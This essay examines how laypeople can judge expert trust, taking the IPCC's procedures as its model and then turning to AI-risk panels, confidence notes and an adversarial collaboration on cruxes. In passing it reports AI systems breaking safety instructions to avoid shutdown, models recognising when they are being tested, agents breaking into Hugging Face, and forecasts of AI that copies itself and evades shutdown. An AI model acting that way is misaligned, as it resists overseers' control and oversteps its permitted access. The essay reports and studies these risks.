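Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest two signs that scientists weigh errors as the public would. One is a "hybrid forum", such as a citizens' jury, in which a representative group of laypeople spends days or weeks questioning scientists. The other is diversity among the scientists. Avitabile and Demichelis find these signs only partly convincing, because such forums are rare and it is unclear how much diversity helps with a particular problem. Members of the public may also disagree about which errors are worse. A health service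 wants high vaccination rates to protect everybody, but a parent whose neighbours are all vaccinated may want stronger proof of safety before vaccinating a child.

### Does an expert need the public's trust?

Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2023) would give the public even more authority. In *Expertise, disagreement, and trust in vaccine science and policy*, they argue that someone has expert authority on matters affecting the public only if the relevant public trusts them. They start with an example from September 2021, when British vaccine advisers declined to recommend Covid vaccines for all healthy 12- to 15-year-olds. American officials did recommend them, and the British government authorised them a few days later, partly to keep children in school.

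Giubilini and colleagues think the approval of other experts is a fragile basis for authority. Experts may side with the majority to protect their careers, or hide their doubts to avoid being ostracised. The vaccine decision also required a value judgment about how much evidence of safety was enough, and vaccine experts have no special expertise in making that judgment.

Watson replies that this makes authority depend on the wrong people. If nobody can be an expert without public trust, the public can never be wrong to distrust an expert, because anyone it distrusts isn't one. And if people trusted creationists and evolutionary biologists equally, both would have authority despite contradicting each other. Watson also rejects a more charitable reading, in which experts have authority when the public sees reasons to trust them. Even if the doctors who blamed disease on bad air had been humbler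 and more open than the doctors who blamed germs, laypeople should still have believed the doctors who blamed germs.

Watson is right that being trusted does not put anyone in a better position to know. But the worry about establishments is that outsiders cannot tell who is in that position, and his point doesn't answer it. He relies on training, independent review and the scrutiny of peers, all of which the establishment runs. He also doesn't defend Anderson's kind of test. He thinks deceivers can imitate the usual signs of expertise, and that these signs become less reliable as the stakes rise. He recommends that laypeople get to know experts in neighbouring fields, who can help them judge whom to trust. This is a personal version of Nguyen's indirect calibration, and it works only for people who know such experts.

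Watson also warns against letting public pressure overrule experts. In 1995 Shell planned to sink Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic, but protests persuaded it to bring the buoy ashore. Watson quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who says that all parties later accepted that sinking it would have been better for the environment. Greenpeace, which led the protests, apologised for greatly overestimating the oil on board but continued to oppose dumping at sea on principle. Experts could settle which option would cause less pollution, but they had no special authority over whether a company should be allowed to dump at sea.

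### What is the establishment in AI?

Universities, journals and national academies largely agree about climate change, so the establishment is fairly easy to identify. In AI, the groups that hold power disagree, and each side tends to call another group dominant.

Researchers who study the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, often regard the companies and the people who warn of extinction as a single establishment. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues said that an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems dwelt on hypothetical risks and neglected present harms. Many of the people who warn of extinction see themselves as outsiders facing very rich companies. Doubters reply that this group includes two Turing Award winners and the heads of leading companies, and that philanthropists who share its worries have paid for AI advisers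 in the US Congress.

These accusations can all be partly true, because they concern different kinds of power. A layperson will learn more by asking what each institution can stop its critics from doing. AI companies can stop outsiders from testing their newest models, so a lack of published criticism is very weak evidence that such a model is safe.

A company can also try to stop its own researchers from publishing. In 2020 Google told Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected and soon lost her job. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. A senior manager defended the demand by saying the paper ignored relevant research. A peer-reviewed conference published the paper in 2021, so in this case peer review helped a critic of a powerful company.

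Funders of safety research have power because they award grants, and academics have it because they decide which papers conferences accept. The shortage of papers on extinction in 2010 was therefore only weak evidence against the people who gave early warnings. Anderson's scale doesn't always favour the companies, either. A researcher whose employer keeps all her work secret may be only on the fifth step, even if she understands the newest models better than almost any professor.

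Laypeople's experience is more useful for judging present harms than the risk of extinction. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a security video. He didn't need to understand the software to know he was innocent or to describe how the police had treated the match. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe, so neither those who warn of one nor those who doubt the warnings can appeal to local knowledge as the Cumbrian farmers could.

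The public does have a claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that finds no clear sign of danger in a new model still has to decide how sure to be before releasing it, and many of the people who would suffer from a mistake are not its customers. People may also disagree about how much risk to accept, since someone with an incurable disease may accept more than a healthy person in return for faster medical research. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, shifts attention from trustworthy experts to trustworthy institutions. The same shift makes sense here, because even an honest employee may have no say in the release.

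## Can an assessment panel judge for the public?

A layperson who can't judge every AI company and critic separately could look for an institution that has already weighed the evidence. One such institution is a consensus assessment body, a panel of experts who review a field's research and report what the field agrees on, what it disputes and what nobody knows. The layperson then has to judge one procedure instead of hundreds of scientists. Much of that takes no scientific training, because anyone can ask who picked the authors, who could object to the draft, and how the authors responded to objections.

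This saves a lot of work, because the same procedure produces every conclusion in a report. But one flaw in the procedure can affect them all. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Anderson cited as evidence of a consensus, has been running since 1988, so people have had time to find its flaws.

### How the climate panel works

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its members are governments, which elect a bureau of scientists to run each assessment. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the bureau chooses authors from these lists and from other scientists whose work it knows. Each author team should cover the range of scientific views, come from different regions and include some people who are new to the IPCC.

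Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, normally for eight weeks, and then experts and governments review a second. Each chapter usually has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the material they oversee. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, says the editors' duties include making sure that genuine controversies appear in the text. The IPCC later puts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies online. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change received more than 78,000 comments.

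These records let outsiders apply Anderson's responsibility test to the panel. Stephen McIntyre, who had criticised the hockey stick, was a reviewer for the 2007 report and asked its authors to show the post-1960 decline in one set of tree-ring data. They refused but said they would discuss it in the text. Readers can read this exchange and decide whether the answer was good enough. People who saw Phil Jones's 1999 graph, which hid the same decline, had no such record to consult.

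The IPCC also expects authors to express uncertainty in standard terms. They describe their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. If they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
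| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Fixed meanings for terms like "very likely" make the panel easier to hold to account. If more than a tenth of the forecasts it gives that label turn out wrong, it has been overconfident. Nobody could check a list of things that "may" happen that way.

Finally, governments go line by line through the Summary for Policymakers, the only part most politicians and journalists read. *Governmental Approval*, based partly on its author's observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes this process as both diplomacy and scientific discussion, because the wording can affect climate negotiations. *Politics of Approval* similarly argues that political struggle within the IPCC is most visible at these sessions.

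Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation, complained in 2014 that governments had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on his subject. Any government could block a passage that made it uncomfortable. The full chapter remained available, so readers could find what the summary left out.

Governments can remove an awkward finding more easily than they can insert a false one, because the IPCC requires the summary to be consistent with the full report, whose authors are present to check. A layperson should therefore infer little from what the summary omits. But the sentences that remain are unusually credible, since oil exporters and low-lying islands have both accepted them. Few other documents on a disputed science come as close to being a public licence in Nguyen's sense, one that all sides recognise.

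### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's best-known mistake is in its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change. The chapter on Asia put a "very high" likelihood on the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate, but they are too large to melt that quickly. The chapter cited a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views.

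According to the chapter's next sentence, the glaciers would probably shrink to 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, by 2035. Any careful reader could have noticed that glaciers covering that area would not have disappeared. Reviewers questioned the passage, and Japan's government asked how certain the claim was, but the date stayed in.

In November 2009 a paper from India's environment ministry questioned whether the glaciers were retreating unusually fast. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the 2035 date was poorly substantiated. Under Anderson's responsibility test, the correction counts in the IPCC's favour, but Pachauri's insult counts against him.

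The mistake was one claim in a volume of nearly a thousand pages. It did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, and it had no bearing on whether people were warming the planet, a question covered in a different volume. It is more worrying as evidence about the review process, because reviewers had raised the right question and the authors had not dealt with it.

In 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the panel's procedures. The council's committee concluded that the process had worked well overall, but that review editors needed to make sure authors responded to comments. It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in statements too vague to be wrong. For example, the 2007 summary said that in some African countries, yields from rain-fed farming "could be reduced by up to 50%" by 2020, which is compatible with almost no reduction.

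The committee also recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, the IPCC's first. Governments adopted one in 2011, along with a protocol for investigating possible errors. The IPCC (2011) changed its procedures further at a meeting in Kampala that November.

### What agreement can hide

A panel can also mislead people by reporting only what its members agree on. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. Its 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres for the last decade of the century. The new range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel thought scientists understood it too poorly to give a figure. The panel explained this in the report, but many people saw only the numbers, and some newspapers treated the lower maximum as good news.

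The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised this approach in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that the IPCC had already established its main findings and should now give extreme possibilities as much attention as points of agreement. Oppenheimer returned to the case in 2014 with the political scientist Robert Keohane and the political theorist Melissa Lane. They proposed that scientists who advise the public should aim to be honest, precise, relevant to their audience, open about their process, and clear about how uncertain their conclusions are.

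These aims can conflict. Leaving out the ice sheets made the 2007 range more precise but less useful to a city deciding how high to build a sea wall.

The IPCC dealt with the problem better in 2021. It gave a likely sea-level rise of 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100, depending on emissions. It also said that it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres if emissions were very high, though it had low confidence in that figure. Someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station can plan for two metres, knowing that the IPCC did not call such a rise likely.

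The more a panel's members disagree, the less a reader can learn from what they all accept. Suppose five members put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. All of them could agree that a catastrophe "cannot be ruled out", but a reader would not learn from this whether they thought it remote or almost as likely as not.

### Two panels on AI

Governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for an international review of the evidence on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser, but the experts had the final say over the text. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends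 Solutions*, the UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* outlines the procedures for the first edition. Under these, the writers are asked to explain where and why experts disagree. If they can't settle their own differences, the report can note the dissent.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. His public warnings and his nonprofit's donors are reasons to check how fairly the report treats people who disagree with him, though they do not show that it is slanted. The report names its contributors' employers, so readers can look for other interests.

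The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They must review existing research and publish an annual report that informs policy without recommending any, and they may not cover military uses.

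The UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The US representative objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reports. The panel is therefore not a public licence, because the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, does not accept it.

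Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the UN General Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, or say what should happen when a member has a conflict. Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members by country but not by employer, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn, for example, that Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind or that Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. The report does name its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund.

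The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and left its working methods undefined. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel has not shown how it secures its independence. They think it needs to, or the public will find it hard to tell the panel from an interest group.

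Members of the panel say that the report represents their "broad consensus" and that nobody has to endorse every point, so a reader cannot tell which points anyone rejected. The text could look the same even if ten of the 40 members thought the passage on losing control of AI was wrong. Before the UN set up the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed notes of dissent, and two-thirds votes where an advisory council could not agree. The notes would have shown readers where members disagreed.

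A panel of 40 can also miss a minority view. If 5% of a field's experts hold some view, a random panel of that size has about a 13% chance of including none of them. The IPCC reduces this risk by inviting outside reviewers, but the UN panel left wider consultation until after its preliminary report.

It wrote that report in about three months, and there are signs of haste. According to the United Nations summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, counted from 1940, and applies only to the United States. This discrepancy matters less than the glacier mistake, but readers can also find it by comparing two passages. On the United Nations website, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, describes the realities in the report as "independently verified". That claims too much, because the panel reviewed other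 people's studies and did not repeat them.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members or authors | Hundreds of authors, chosen by elected scientists | Over 100 experts, with advisers nominated by governments | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly |
| Final say on the text | Authors for the chapters, governments for the summary | The experts | The members |
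| Disagreement | Authors must identify rival views with significant support | Writers should explain it and can note dissent | Members need not endorse every point |
| Conflicts of interest | Policy since 2011 | Contributors' employers listed | Members must disclose them, but the UN need not publish them |

### What the panels report about losing control

The UN panel's members write that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. They cite laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and they say the risk of losing control grows as systems gain more freedom to act. They warn that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

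They do not say how likely this is, or how much experts disagree about it. Yet the United Nations panel had a mandate to document disagreement, and it did so for economics, comparing forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold. Its seven examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions include jobs and the malicious use of biology, but not loss of control. A reader could easily conclude that experts disagree about AI's effect on the economy but not about its danger to humanity.

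In one passage, the only source for the claim that methods of control remain underdeveloped is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The claim may well be true, but a 2015 paper can't show what researchers had achieved by 2026.

The International AI Safety Report is more reassuring about the present. According to an outside summary, AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report assesses that current systems lack the abilities needed for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. The report also says that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes dangerous abilities harder to detect.

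Part of the difference is in what "loss of control" means. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel refers to losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could include an agent that ignores instructions for an hour before somebody stops it. OpenAI's agents got out of control in this weaker sense when they broke into Hugging Face, but the company contained them.

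Agreement between the two reports doesn't amount to two independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the other panel, whose report cites the first one repeatedly. A reader who gives both reports full weight is partly counting the same evidence twice, as with Goldman's guru.

### What can a panel offer without a consensus?

A panel can still establish what both sides accept. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who finds the idea absurd can agree that today's AI systems sometimes break their instructions, and that nobody can guarantee that they will follow them. Anyone who denies either point can be judged on the evidence, even while it remains unsettled whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

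A panel can also show where experts disagree. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers learn more from this than from "may", because they can see that the third group wants precautions even though it thinks loss of control fairly unlikely. Surveys can show how many people hold each view, but a panel can also explain their reasons.

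A layperson cannot tell from such a map whom to believe. Suppose a panel would report disagreement among experts 95% of the time when a danger is real, and 90% of the time when it is not. Someone who started at even odds and then read a report of disagreement should be only 51% confident that the danger is real. Such a report is, however, strong evidence against anyone who claims that all serious experts are on one side.

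In *When the Experts Are Uncertain* (2014), Lane argues that laypeople have to engage to some extent with experts' claims, as well as judge the experts. She observes that sceptics about democracy and optimists such as Anderson both assume laypeople should judge only the experts.

In the sea-level case, a voter who checked only the IPCC's procedure would have found it respectable and accepted 59 centimetres as the maximum. To use the figure well, the voter also had to notice that it left out part of the melting ice, and ask whether that mattered for the sea wall. Noticing the omission takes careful reading, but the voter does not need to redo the science or know how ice sheets flow.

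Levy would object that laypeople who assess scientific claims are trespassing, and his objection is stronger for AI than for sea levels. The inventors of the technology disagree about whether a very capable system would seek power, and a citizen who reads both sides' arguments is unlikely to settle the question. But the citizen can find out whether a warning is about today's systems or future ones, and what the speaker means by "losing control".

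Citizens also have to judge what to do in the meantime. The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can act before they have good evidence or wait for it and risk acting too late. Experts can estimate how long better evidence would take and how much harm each mistake would do. But two voters could accept everything in the panel's report and still vote differently on whether to slow AI down, because each would rather risk a different mistake.

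## Do confidence notes and stated cruxes show that a writer can be trusted?

Most arguments about AI catastrophe never go through an assessment panel. They appear on blogs, forums and research groups' websites, where nobody has to review them before publication. Many writers there try to earn readers' trust by saying how sure they are, how they did their research and what would change their minds. A layperson can easily see whether a writer does this, but will find it harder to judge how much trust it deserves.

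### Showing one's reasoning

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research, published an influential guide to these habits in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, wrote it and called the habits "reasoning transparency". He thinks people read an analysis to find out how much it should change their minds, so he advises writers to open with their main conclusions, show which evidence matters most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it. That support may be a careful reading of the research, a quick skim or a vague impression from conversations. In a report on sleep, he introduced one claim with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase he thinks would rarely appear in a scientific paper.

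One of Muehlhauser's examples is his own report on when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", roughly, machines that can do most human work. He gave a 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years and called the estimate "unstable and uncertain". He thought it could arrive within a decade or take more than a century, so anyone who cites him as confidently predicting either is misrepresenting him. The interval doesn't show whether 70% was the right number, and Muehlhauser says his readers need not assume that his predictions are well calibrated (that things he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time).

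On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, many writers begin with a line labelled "epistemic status". They might say there that the post is speculation, or that they spent a weekend on it and have no training in the subject. Muehlhauser recommends longer notes like these. When he wrote about forecasts of machine intelligence, for example, he told readers that he had not searched the literature, because he had followed the small field since 2011 and thought he knew where to find the best work. A critic who reads this knows to look for forecasts he missed.

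The most useful confidence notes are specific enough for readers to check. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five systematic reviews of a certain kind. Anyone who can search a medical database can look for five that he missed.

Other notes give a reader nothing to check. Muehlhauser quotes a post whose author says his view rests on "a large number of undocumented conversations". That is candid, but a critic can't examine the conversations. The funder Open Philanthropy says in *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that explaining nearly all of one's reasoning is a suitable goal for the charity evaluator GiveWell but not for itself.

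A single probability can also hide how little a writer knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side definitely has a star, and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could therefore be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, and a writer who gives only one of these figures hides the gap. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk comes from this kind of ignorance, not from randomness. One of the posts Muehlhauser quotes partly deals with the problem by giving two figures for the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years: at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness".

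### The humility heuristic

The philosopher Mattias Skipper, in *The Humility Heuristic*, argues that people worth trusting admit to what they don't know. Let Tp mean that an adviser asserts a claim p, and Hq that the adviser admits to not knowing whether some other claim q is true. His heuristic is then

P(p | Tp and Hq) > P(p | Tp)

A listener should be more confident in an adviser's claim if the adviser has also admitted ignorance about another question. Skipper imagines a foreign minister at a press conference who says she does not know enough to say whether a certain country has weapons of mass destruction, and then says that a certain policy would work. Her admission gives reporters some reason to think she would not have made the claim about the policy if it were false.

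Skipper proves that the inequality holds whenever three conditions are met:

1. P(Tp | not-p and Hq) < P(Tp | not-p). If p is false, an adviser who has admitted ignorance about q is less likely to assert p.
2. P(p | Hq) ≥ P(p). The admission is not evidence against p.
3. P(Tp | Hq) ≥ P(Tp). The admission does not make the adviser less likely to assert p.

The first condition matters most. Skipper thinks it usually holds because people who admit ignorance on one subject tend to be more reluctant to say false things in general. It can fail if the person had no choice but to admit ignorance, like a pupil who can't translate a French sentence in front of the class, or if they have a motive to lie about p but not about q. The second condition fails if someone would have told the adviser q had p been true. The third fails when a person says that Paris is the capital of France but admits to not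 knowing the capital of Italy. Few people know only the first, so a listener should suspect confusion.

Suppose that half of all advisers are careful and half are careless. Both kinds assert p 80% of the time when it is true. When it is false, careful advisers assert it 10% of the time and careless ones 60%. A listener who starts at even odds and can't tell which kind an adviser is should be 70% confident in p after the adviser asserts it. Now suppose that 60% of careful advisers, but only 20% of careless ones, admit that they don't know something else. If the adviser has made such an admission, the listener should be 78% confident.

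This example doesn't meet Skipper's third condition, because the advisers who admit ignorance make fewer false assertions and so assert p less often overall, but the heuristic still holds. His three conditions together guarantee it, but none is necessary by itself.

Skipper claims only that an admission of ignorance should raise trust at least slightly. He applies this to epistemic trespassing, in which experts make claims outside their field. Linus Pauling, the chemist who rejected Shechtman's crystals, did this when he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. On Skipper's view, an expert who has declined to comment outside their field deserves a little more trust than one with no such history. In the AI dispute, this would slightly favour a machine-learning researcher, worried or not, who says they don't know how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

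The heuristic does not cover hedged assertions, such as "I suspect he committed the crime, but I don't know for sure". This excludes much of what people write in epistemic status notes, which usually concern the post's own claims. Adding "but I may be wrong" to "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" does not make the sentence better evidence of a catastrophe. The hedge may, however, make the writer slightly more credible when they say without hedging what happened in an experiment.

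### When an admission is cheap

In the example above, the admission helps only because careless advisers make it less often. If they learn that it wins trust, and 60% of them start making it too, the listener should go back to being 70% confident.

Skipper considers a corrupt politician who professes ignorance about education so that voters will believe him about fossil fuels. Voters who suspect the trick should ignore the admission, but Skipper sees no obvious defence for those who don't. He still thinks it is worth treating such admissions as a sign of trustworthiness, because people can fake other signs too, for example by bribing experts to endorse them.

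Confidence notes can stop distinguishing careful writers from careless ones even when no one is dishonest. On a forum where nearly every post has an epistemic status, both kinds of writer include one out of habit. Elsewhere, leaving it out is little evidence of carelessness. Muehlhauser observes that many scientific papers barely mention how confident their authors are in particular claims, so a doubter who writes for journals or newspapers should not lose credit for following their conventions.

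An admission is better evidence of trustworthiness when a careless or dishonest writer would want to avoid making it. Someone who warns of AI catastrophe risks almost nothing by saying they might be wrong about dates, and may even sound wise. They risk more by admitting that no experiment supports a crucial step of their argument, because opponents can quote the admission. A skeptic takes a similar risk by listing things AI can now do that they said it would not be able to do.

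In a report on which animals are conscious, Muehlhauser admitted that he had held his four main assumptions before he began, and that he had become more convinced of them, perhaps only through confirmation bias. The admission weakened his own case, because it gave readers a reason not to treat his investigation as independent support for those assumptions.

A writer who puts "low confidence" above a page of confident predictions can take credit if the predictions come true and use the note to deflect criticism if they don't. A layperson can check whether the writer repeats that doubt in the conclusion and in interviews.

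### Looking for cruxes

Naming a crux is riskier for a writer than admitting ignorance, because later events may publicly count against their view. It also helps opponents see which arguments are worth having. If a skeptic would change their mind after seeing AI systems resist being shut down, they and someone who warns of catastrophe can discuss how to test for that instead of arguing about the whole danger. Some writers look for a "double crux", a disputed claim that both people's conclusions depend on.

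*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the full account of the Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

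For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants debated online and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance of AI causing an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

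The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

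The two sides and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives median answers for five events that could happen by 2030. The medians before considering any of these events were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
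|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution for controlling AI's aims | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
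| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The first event was the best crux for bringing the two sides closer, but it would not bring them to a midpoint between their views. Sceptics would become ten times more worried if testers found these abilities, but they thought such a finding very unlikely. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case in which testers have not found them by 2030 and the concerned participants become slightly less worried.

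Rosenberg and colleagues publish enough numbers for a reader to check how much this crux would help. They illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If testers found the abilities, Blake would say 0.22% and Yael 30.5%, which would put them further apart. If not, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Combining their forecasts gives a 22.2% chance of the finding, so the expected gap, in percentage points, is

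0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The gap started at 22.7 points, so the best crux would close only about 5% of it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the remaining gap as 21.48 points instead of 21.7, apparently because they applied a percentage calculated on a logarithmic scale to the ordinary gap. The error does not affect their conclusion, and readers can find it only because the researchers showed their working.

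Sceptics may barely change their estimates without being stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk amounts to 0.1%. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had collaborated with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

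For each side, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned participants would become much less worried if leading safety researchers did, while the median sceptic's view would not change. This fits Nguyen's fear that people who disagree about a question will also choose different experts to correct them.

The search did clarify what the two sides disagree about. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, compared with 2450 for the median sceptic. The two groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction,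 the loss of half the population or widespread misery: 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. A layperson can ask which of these assumptions a speaker is relying on, even if neither side is likely to abandon its own.

### Who has to reply?

Anderson wants scientists to answer to other competent inquirers. Confidence notes and cruxes help critics find the weak points in an argument, but they don't ensure that a competent critic will look. A journal editor at least has to find reviewers and make the author respond to them. On a forum, commenters may share the author's assumptions, and an expert who thinks the subject is silly probably won't read the post.

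A writer can also list every doubt about an argument and then ignore a critic who raises one of them. Under Anderson's test, this counts against the writer, however humble the original post was.

A stated crux makes that test easier to apply. A layperson can look up whether the event has happened and what the writer said afterwards. They have less need to ask an expert whether the event matters, because the writer has already said it does. The wording still has to be clear. One concerned participant said their forecast depended heavily on what counted as resisting shutdown, and a sceptic thought AI might meet the description "only barely".

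The adversarial collaboration provided the critics that a blog post lacks. The researchers paid participants, matched them with opponents and asked them to summarise each other's views. But the collaboration lasted only eight weeks, and participants appear in the published report under aliases. In 2030 anyone will be able to check whether testers have found the dangerous abilities, but the public won't be able to check whether Blake and Yael changed their estimates as they said they would. A writer who states a crux under their own name is easier to hold to it.
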